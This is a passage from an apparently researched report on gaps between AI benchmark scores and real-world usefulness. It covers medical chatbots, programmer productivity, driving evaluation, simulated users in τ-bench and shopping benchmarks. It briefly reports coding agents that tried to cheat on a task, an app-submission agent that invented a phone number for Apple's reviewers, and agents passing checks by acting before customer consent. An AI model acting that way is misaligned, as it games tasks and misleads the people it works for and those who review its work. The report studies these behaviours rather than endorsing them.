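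GDPval's 44 occupations are a small part of the labour market. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, tries to measure how much of that market is covered by benchmarks. It uses the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations, which are divided into 18,797 tasks. Lawyers, for example, have 22 tasks, including drafting contracts and supervising assistants. Mercor had a language model match each test item in 29 benchmarks to the tasks it resembled, and counted a task as covered if at least five items matched it.

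Only 924 tasks met that standard, about 5% of the total, and only 208 occupations had even one such task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The gaps are uneven:

| Job family | Occupations with at least one covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Law | 5 of 7 |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
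| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

The benchmarks also miss work that AI could plausibly do. They cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely touch those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed to AI.

Mercor has a commercial reason to find gaps. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), its chief executive offers companies "the data and evaluation needed" to build their own models. Mercor's method also leans towards low coverage, because the company left out benchmarks that leading models have already mastered and those that only ask questions, and capped the number of benchmarks in each job family. Mercor calls the results provisional and says the size of the bias is hard to bound. But even if true coverage were three times as high, about 85% of the tasks would still lack five test items.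 A task can also count as covered when the test misses most of what matters, as the maintainers' reviews showed for programming.

### Medical advice with a person in the loop

A model that does a task well on its own may still be little help to someone who uses it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Raman and colleagues analysed the data from this trial.

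Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems. Each participant read two of them, chose a level of care from five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Three groups had help from a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group between August and October 2024.

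The models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using them did so only about 34% of the time. The gap was smaller for choosing the right level of care, which the models alone did 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2% of the time. The control group, which had no chatbots, chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users. It did better at naming relevant conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, those odds would mean that about 47% of the control group did.

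The 60-point gap between the models and their users probably overstates how much accuracy is lost when people use the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and wrong guesses weren't penalized. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list would have had an advantage. For the level of care, where everyone had to pick one option, the gap was about 13 points. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this problem, since people in both groups answered in the same way. It is also the more important result for anyone deciding whether to offer the public a chatbot.

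Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find where the information went missing. Some of it never reached the model:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The model that did worst when tested alone did best in conversation, but this could be due to chance, because the margins of error in conversation are about six points each way. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed, though in seven of those the person supplied more later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

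More information was lost between the models' replies and people's answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions people then put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

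Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors could reach the final diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history in 66 cases. A chatbot that asked better questions might recover much of the missing information, but a test that supplies the full case at the start would not show this.

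Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition that fewer than 20% of its users got right.

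Simulated patients were little better as stand-ins for real people. The researchers had GPT-4o play the participant in 300 conversations, and it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The results were also unnaturally uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten runs were either all right or all wrong about the level of care. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on the level of care, compared with the roughly 10 points expected from a good stand-in. For the conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and real scores.

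The participants were imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them more or less carefully. The models are also old, but the researchers reply in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. Newer systems have been tested with people in at least one larger trial. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* records 6,360 participants and a finish date of July 2025. Participants gave answers before and after using either DeepSeek or a search engine, according to Veeva's copy of the registry entry. That design can show whether a tool improved a person's answer, which Bean and colleagues could only infer by comparing groups.

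### Do programmers work faster with AI?

In a METR study, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), even though programmers know their subject far better than most patients know medicine and so should find it easier to judge an AI's suggestions. The study ran from February to June 2025, when the main tools used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. There were 246 tasks in total, according to domenic.me, a participant's blog. The developers thought AI was speeding them up, according to *METR’s developer productivity research*.

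The best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so METR and other experts had not expected a slowdown. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the result slightly less surprising, but that gap can't be the whole explanation. By METR's rough estimate, repairing one of the agent's solutions took 42 minutes on average, including those that failed the tests, compared with 78 minutes for the original human work. A developer who started from the agent's attempt should still have saved time, unless writing instructions, waiting and reading the output used up the difference.

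METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

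Both of the later intervals include zero. METR also considers the results unreliable because some developers avoided working without AI. Many had come to like it so much that they would not take part if they had to do half their work without it. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

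Suppose that AI makes no difference to 60 of a developer's 100 tasks and halves the time for the other 40. The average saving is 20%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment contains 60 tasks with no saving and 20 with a saving of 50%, and the average drops to 12.5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made them less willing to work without AI. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

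The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Selection could be hiding some of the speed-up, but *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speed-up of only about 20% when it reanalyses the data with assumptions chosen to favour AI. People's own estimates are far higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Respondents also thought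 that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial that found a slowdown.

Those were different people doing different work, so both could be right. METR believes developers were gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, and this seems likely, but neither the experiment nor the survey reliably measures how much.

### When benchmarks understate what a system can do

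Scores can also understate a model's ability, partly because readers tend to compare them with 100%, which the people who do the work would not reach either. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, describes how Mercor gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. The accountants averaged about 37%. GPT-5 scored about 69% on the same tasks, which would look mediocre without the human figure. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, was right on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes on each, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

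The study was small, used well-defined tasks of medium length, and came from a company that sells evaluations. An accountant in an office can ask a colleague what an ambiguous instruction means, which may be a large part of being good at the job. Barton also notes that AI seems to have added little, if anything, to measured US productivity growth, even though scores have risen sharply.

Faulty tests can also fail correct work, as when coding tests in OpenAI's audits rejected working fixes. METR checked 27 of its SWE-bench issues for this problem and found it in only one, so it probably had little effect on the merge study. OpenAI found a far higher rate because it audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up.

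Tests of medical advice have a similar weakness. An earlier evaluation reported that ChatGPT Health sent more than half of emergency cases to less urgent care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers asked for advice both in the original exam-like format and in messages like those a patient would write, then removed parts of the exam format to see which ones caused the failures. They concluded that the format accounted for some of them. The study doesn't contradict Bean and colleagues, because no patients took part, and a model could give better advice than an exam suggests but still fail to get it across to patients.

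Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks both overstate and understate what AI systems can do because of how they are designed. A benchmark needs tasks with precise instructions and automatic grading. Developers can easily train on such tasks, and some platforms that host benchmarks are also used for training. Scores then rise faster than ability on work that can't be graded automatically. Benchmarks also leave out most of what makes real work messy, such as unclear requests and unexpected events.

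The same need for cheap, automatic grading can hide what a system can do. An agent may fail a web task because it met a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, even though it could have done everything else. In real use, a person would solve the puzzle and let the agent carry on. Limited budgets can also hide ability. An engineer at Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude write a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions for a computer) that could compile the Linux kernel. No benchmark can spend that much on each of several hundred tasks. An average over many attempts also doesn't show the best a system can do with enough time and support.

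AI agents that fail on their own can sometimes succeed with human help. In one experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, researchers asked two coding agents to train a small neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and tried to cheat when they worked alone, but one succeeded with guidance from the researchers. Its network could carry out calculations longer than any in its training data.

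Kapoor and colleagues want more tests of this kind, which they call open-world evaluations. An agent attempts one or a few long tasks in a real setting, and people may step in when it gets stuck. Researchers read the record of what it did instead of computing an average score. Kapoor and colleagues present these tests as a complement to benchmarks.

For their own test, the researchers asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the steps after it. The agent had to produce screenshots, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and satisfy reviewers the researchers did not control. It had a computer, an email account and a developer account, and it could ask for help, but the researchers told it that unnecessary requests would count against it. They first did two practice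 runs to fix faults in the set-up, which took them about eight hours of work.

The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within 45 minutes, for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it. The agent kept checking the app's status during that time, and those checks made up most of the total cost of about $1,000. It needed one avoidable intervention, when it could not find login details that the researchers had already given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. The finished app works well except for a sound switch that does nothing, and one screenshot in its listing has obvious formatting errors.

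A test that graded only the finished product might have recorded a success and missed the invented phone number, which the researchers noticed only when they went back through the logs. A stricter benchmark that allowed no help might have recorded a failure because of the lost login details. Neither result would have helped Apple much, because its problem is that spammers may soon submit thousands of apps. The researchers warned the company four weeks before they published.

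Open-world evaluations have serious weaknesses, most of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Other researchers can't repeat one exactly, and luck can affect the result more than the difference between two agents does, so these evaluations are unsuitable for ranking agents. Help from people makes it less clear who did the work, and an agent with internet access may find a solution that someone else has published. People can also disagree about what a success means. The C compiler was impressive evidence that an agent could work productively for a long time, but some users complained that it failed on the simplest possible program when they first installed it.

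The iPhone test used a model from early 2026, and a newer one might not lose its login details. Apple needs to know only that an agent can get an app through review at least once. But a company thinking of paying for such an agent would have to run the test many more times to find out how often it would succeed.

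## Why is the gap wider for systems that interact with a user or an environment?

When an agent submits an app to Apple, each action changes what it has to deal with next. Most benchmark questions, however, stay the same whatever the model answered earlier.

Open-loop evaluation scores a system's outputs on fixed inputs, so the outputs can't affect what comes next. In driving research, for example, a model receives video of a real journey and proposes a path, and the score depends on how close that path is to the driver's. The next frame is the same whatever path the model proposes. Closed-loop evaluation lets the system's actions change its later inputs. If the model steers left, a simulator generates the next view from further left.

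A test with many turns is still open-loop if its later prompts are fixed in advance. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) excludes such scripted dialogues from interactive evaluation. Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they can't measure accumulating errors, interaction with others or recovery from mistakes.

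### Small errors accumulate

Suppose a task has N steps, a system gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. If the errors are independent, then:

P(success) = p^N

A system that is 99% reliable per step completes a 50-step task about 61% of the time, while one that is 98% reliable completes it about 36% of the time. A test of single steps would show a difference of one percentage point, which a buyer might well ignore.

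The formula underestimates the success rate when a system can repair its mistakes. If the 99% system fixes nine out of ten errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and its success rate over 50 steps rises to 95%.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on 19 models that had to complete chains of requests to business software. Multiplying the models' success rates on the separate subtasks predicted that they would complete about 41% of the 20-subtask chains, but they completed 74%. That figure excludes chains that no model passed, and including them lowers it to 61%. The grader also checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on, so a model could skip other subtasks and still pass. Even so, errors did not simply compound from one subtask to the next. In 77% of the failed runs, the model had made all the right changes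 and went wrong only in delivering its final answer.

Other agents do worse than the formula predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B, a fairly small model, completed 75.8% of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, it completed 22%, while the formula predicts 33%. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Harder tasks may account for some of this. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment comparing repeated runs of the same task by the same model. After an agent made one unusual tool call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too.

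p^N is a reasonable first guess, but the result depends heavily on whether the agent recovers from errors, and it often doesn't. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a benchmark of 507 customer-service and office tasks. On average across 12 models, 77.5% of failed runs contained a tool error or an unsuccessful search from which the agent never recovered.

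### One mistake leads to unfamiliar situations

In the formula, every step is equally hard, but a mistake can make the next step harder. This matters most for systems that learn by copying an expert, because an expert makes few mistakes and so provides few examples of how to recover from them.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the system chooses a different action from the expert's, measured in situations the expert gets into. Let T be the number of steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Then:

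system's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T² × ε

There are two factors of T because a longer task gives the system more chances to make its first mistake and more steps to get wrong afterwards. Suppose ε is 1%, and a system that has made one mistake is lost and gets every later step wrong:

| Steps | Expected mistakes if the system always recovers at once | Expected mistakes if it never recovers |
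|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37.2 |

The system that never recovers makes nearly four times as many mistakes in 20 steps as in 10. This growth slows on longer tasks because a system can't make more mistakes than there are steps. An open-loop test would give both systems the same 1% error rate.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems are as bad as the bound allows, but also show when it is too pessimistic. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is measured in the situations the system itself gets into, the extra cost is at most u × T × ε. When the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion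 to the length of the task. For example, u is small for a car that drifts towards the kerb, because the expert can steer back, but it may be large for an agent that deletes a customer's only copy of a file, because the expert can't restore it.

The training method DAgger collects data from the situations a system reaches through its own actions. The system acts, an expert labels those situations with the right action, and the system trains on everything collected so far. An evaluator who wants to know the error rate in those situations also has to let the system act.

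### People change the task

A benchmark question usually supplies everything needed to answer it, but people reveal what they want bit by bit. In one of Microsoft's tasks, a simulated customer asks for a quiet hotel room and gives the booking reference only if asked. People also change their minds. A traveller who learns that moving a flight costs $200 may decide to cancel instead.

Many outcomes can also be acceptable. A driver behind a parked van can wait or pull out, but an open-loop test may compare the model only with what the recorded driver did, and so penalize a valid alternative. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this penalty among the reasons open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. Microsoft avoids a similar problem by checking the records an agent leaves behind instead of the order of its tool calls. That works when only one final state is right,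 but a request to find somewhere nice for a weekend away has no single right answer to check against.

People adapt to the system too. In a study described below, an agent failed to find a customer by name and postcode, so the person playing the customer tried an account name instead. Adaptation can also take weeks, as with the programmers in METR's second experiment who withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These changes in behavior can make a system look better or worse than it is. If customers learn to take their difficult problems elsewhere, a chatbot's success rate will rise while the chatbot becomes less useful to them.

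### Driving models that predict well and crash

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) gave an early and unusually clear demonstration of the gap in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 neural networks to steer a car in a simulator by copying an automated driver, which had access to an exact map and the positions of all other vehicles and pedestrians. They measured how far each network's steering differed from the automated driver's on recorded journeys, then had the networks drive 25 routes in a town that was new to them.

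Prediction error was a poor guide to driving performance. Among the better half of the networks, its correlation with the share of routes completed had an absolute value of only 0.39. Including the obviously bad networks might have raised this figure, but a developer usually has to choose among the better ones.

Two driving networks had similar average errors, but one completed most of its routes and the other crashed every time, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief, large error in a turn barely changes an average taken over hours of driving.

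The correlation rose to 0.54 when the researchers included recordings of journeys in which the automated driver had to correct small disturbances to the steering. It reached 0.77 with two extra cameras, pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. The side cameras show roughly the view from a car that has veered off course, so the increase is good evidence that the original test missed the situations that a network's own steering errors create.

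Measuring steering errors differently also helped. The researchers made 12 comparisons that a developer might make, such as which amount of training data works best. The network with the lowest squared error drove best in only 6 of them. The network whose steering was least often off by more than a tenth of the correct angle drove best in 10.

Researchers have since designed better open-loop scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer open-loop score with results from closed-loop simulation. The older score measures the distance between the planned path and the human driver's. Across seven driving systems, it had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance. (The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the scores it lists give −0.14.) The paper also cites a finding that a simple network can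 get top scores on such a test from the car's own speed and acceleration, without any information about the road.

The newer score, from a benchmark called NAVSIM, rewards the qualities that a good driver needs:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

A collision or leaving the road can therefore reduce the whole score to zero. Eight systems had results on both NAVSIM and the closed-loop test:

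| System | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between the open-loop and closed-loop tests is 0.90, and they order only 3 of the 28 pairs of systems differently. The size of a difference on the open-loop test is a much weaker guide to its size on the closed-loop test. For example, SparseDriveV2 and SafeDrive are 0.4 points apart on the open-loop test and 22 points apart on the closed-loop one.

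SafeDrive has the best safety results of the eight, and Wang and colleagues think it loses points in the simulator for driving too slowly. I'm not sure they're right, because they also write that the closed-loop scoring rules used for these results report slow driving separately.

Scores for eight systems, collected from different papers, aren't enough to establish how well the newer score works. The closed-loop results are also proxies, because the driving took place in a simulator. Simulated road users may not behave like real ones, and *DriveE2E* (2025) acknowledges that they should ideally react to the car being tested. This problem is harder to avoid when testing conversation, because someone has to reply to the system.

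### How τ-bench works

Developers usually have a language model play the user. One widely used benchmark that does this is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at the AI company Sierra. It tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

The simulated user starts with an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the user is a customer named Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has a rulebook and tools for looking up and changing orders. The two models exchange messages until the simulated user ends the conversation.

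A program then checks that the shop's database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's messages included the required information, here the two amounts. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. The designers rewrote the instructions until only one final state was possible. This makes grading fast and objective, but it excludes tasks with several good outcomes, which are common in real life.

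Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass without doing the job properly, for example by processing a return before the customer agrees. *J-tau* (2026) reports that the benchmark still contains some invalid tasks despite revisions. Later versions added telephone support, where the simulated user has tools and the agent has to explain how to use them.

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate is:

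pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n, and the benchmark averages the result over all tasks. Microsoft ran each of its own tasks 20 times. GPT-5.4, the best model it tested, passed 65% of attempts, but it passed all 20 on only 128 tasks (25%) and failed all 20 on 45. If every task had been equally hard, a model with that average would have passed all 20 attempts on about one task in 5,000. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a customer with a particular problem will get help.

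### Simulated users compared with people

Simulated pupils and patients did not behave much like real ones in the studies described earlier. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real people on all 165 τ-bench tasks. They recruited 451 people in the US through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to play the customers, and three different people did each task. They then put 31 language models in the customer's place. The agent always ran on GPT-5.2.

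They summarised the results in an index from 0 to 100, the unweighted average of six measures of similarity to people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7.

| Measure | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How they give information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
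| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Match in the agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

The largest gap is in communication style. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. In one task about returning an air purifier, the simulated customer gave its name and postcode in full sentences and finished in three turns. The human customer took eight turns, answered in fragments and at one point wrote only "I am not sure".

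Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. With four models trained specifically to imitate people or their opinions, the agent succeeded less often than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

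The index exaggerates the problem for someone who only wants to predict success rates. At predicting them, DeepSeek-V3.1 was less than four points worse than another group of people. GPT-4o came even closer, although its communication style was among the least human. A simulator can talk very unlike a customer and still give a fair idea of how often the agent succeeds.

It is hard to make a simulator more realistic through instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people do, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, except within the GPT series. None of the 31 models is newer than early 2026, so today's models may do better.

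*MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that judge models sometimes rated simulated users as realistic even when the variety of words those users produced did not match that of real people. The ratings also changed with the choice of judge model.

### What the automatic reward misses

Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants said it had in 70.6% of the runs that failed τ-bench's automatic check. They judged a third of the runs that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their judgments were only weakly associated with the results of the automatic check (0.17, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same whether or not the agent had passed.

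The check can still be right when it disagrees with a customer. A customer can't see the shop's database, and might be delighted with a refund that the rules forbid. Some tasks also require the agent to refuse, and the check passed 81% of the runs in which people reported that the agent had clearly explained a refusal based on policy. The shop and the customer have different end metrics. τ-bench's check is closer to the shop's, so a company that wants to know whether its customers are satisfied needs to ask them.

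A simulated customer's ratings can't safely replace those of real people. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the length of the rating scale. Its overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

### The four-country study

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar experiment with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used GPT-4o as the agent and began by changing only the simulated user. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference of about nine points is enough to reverse the ranking of two competing agents if their developers test them with different simulators.

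The researchers ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. For the comparison with people, they then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. On these tasks, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with the simulated customer and 45.2% of the time with American participants, an overall gap of about five points. The 45.2% isn't comparable with the 67% to 76% above, which covers all 115 tasks.

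The gaps were larger at particular levels of difficulty. On the three tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the three where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users underestimate agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones.

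Chance could have produced part of this pattern. A system with a 30% chance of passing a task will fail it five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks may be possible. Chance will also have made some tasks look easier than they are. When the researchers reran the tasks with a less polite simulated user, 11 of the 18 moved to a different difficulty level. The change in politeness may explain this, but five runs are also too few to place a task reliably. Chance affects the overall gap of five points much less, because these errors roughly cancel out across tasks.

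The differences between groups of people are harder to attribute to chance. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's 50% was about right for the first group but more than ten points too high for the second. The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, it was almost 19 points, though one of the groups had only 22 members. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

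### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that simulated customers were much more polite than people, and that general-purpose simulators mostly made the agent look better than it was with people. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulated test as too easy overall, while Seshadri and colleagues found it too hard for some tasks. This disagreement may not be real, because the studies used different agents, instructions and participants, and Seshadri and colleagues' result for the hardest tasks is the one most likely to be affected by chance.

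Participants in both studies were role-playing, which limits what either study can show about real customers. Someone paid to return an imaginary air purifier has no money at stake and may not care whether the refund arrives. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to remove conversations in which participants hadn't followed the instructions well enough. This probably removed some careless answers, but may also have removed some realistically difficult customers.

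People playing customers can also make mistakes that real customers wouldn't. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user for 62% of the failures in the first group and 40% in the second. Some of the people may have misread instructions about a stranger's order, whereas real customers know what they bought. But real customers may be angrier or less sure what they want, and they can give up. Neither study shows whether the agents would do better or worse with real customers.

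### What simulators are still good for

The simulated customer in Yao and colleagues' τ-bench cost only about 23 cents per task. Zhou and colleagues want developers to keep using simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between agents. They recommend that people then do a smaller set of tasks, covering every subject and both easy and hard cases, to check whether the agents still rank in the same order.

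That check matters because neither study tested whether simulators rank agents correctly. Each had people talk to only one agent, so the results concern only that agent's success rate. A simulator could rank agents wrongly if some benefit more than others from a polite customer who supplies all the details at once. An agent that never asks questions might benefit more, for example.

Hathidara and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence from an earlier project, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users with detailed profiles ranked AI assistants in much the same order as people did. The project covered only mathematics tutoring and document writing, where the assistant has no orders to change and no company rules to follow.

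## What do shopping benchmarks miss about shopping?

A shopping assistant affects at least three parties. The shopper wants a suitable product at a fair price, the platform wants sales and return visits, and the seller wants its own product chosen. A good purchase can satisfy all of them, but a metric that suits one party can mislead another.

Suppose a shop tests two assistants, each with 1,000 people who want walking boots. Assistant A tends to recommend a stiff, hard-wearing pair, which some buyers return within days. Assistant B recommends a pair at the same price that feels soft from the start but leaks by the first winter.

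| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who clicked on a product | 700 | 600 |
| Shoppers who bought | 100 | 120 |
| Buyers who returned the boots | 20 | 12 |
| Buyers still happy a year later | 70 | 50 |

A does better on clicks. B does better on conversion, the share of visitors who buy, and also on returns, because the leaks start after the return period has ended. The shop keeps 108 sales with B and 80 with A, so it would probably choose B, which would also benefit the seller of the leaky boots. The shoppers would have been better off with A. The shop may eventually lose too if disappointed buyers go elsewhere, but a two-week A/B test would not show that.

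### From matching a product to suiting a person

Early shopping benchmarks avoided this conflict by defining success as finding the right item. WebShop (2022) gives an agent a written request in a simulated shop and rewards it according to how well its choice matches the request. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ShoppingBench*, use a matching score of the same general kind, which compares the agent's choice with a target product:

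match = (title + price + shared features) / (2 + number of target features)

"Title" is 1 if the chosen product's title is similar enough to the target's, and "price" is 1 if the product falls within the target's price range. If the target has four features and the agent's choice has three of them, with an acceptable title and price, the match is 5/6, or 83%. But the task counts as a success only if the match is perfect. GPT-4.1 averaged a match of 83.6% on simple product searches and succeeded in 59.6% of them.

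ShoppingBench adds tasks with vouchers and budgets, using 2.5 million products from the online shop Lazada. In one task, the shopper has 103 to spend and a voucher that takes 10% off orders above 83, with the discount capped at 10. Two products that cost 112 together come to 102 after the discount, so the agent can buy both. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 30.4% of the voucher and budget tasks and 48.2% of all tasks.

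The request still spells out what the shopper wants, and an equally good product with different features counts as a failure. The score is also easy to train for. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on GPT-4.1 runs that the score marked as successful, and its success rate rose from 18.0% to 43.6%. After further training, it beat GPT-4.1 on simple searches, with 60.8%. The small model may have become better at shopping, but practice on one format would also produce a gain like this.

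*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the closed catalogue with the open web. Its 145 tasks ask for real products, and many requests describe a need instead of a list of features. An agent has to work out, for example, that a rice cooker for a family of three or four should hold about three litres. In 48 of the tasks, experts planted a safety risk that the agent has to notice and warn the shopper about. An ordinary matching score would not count such a warning.

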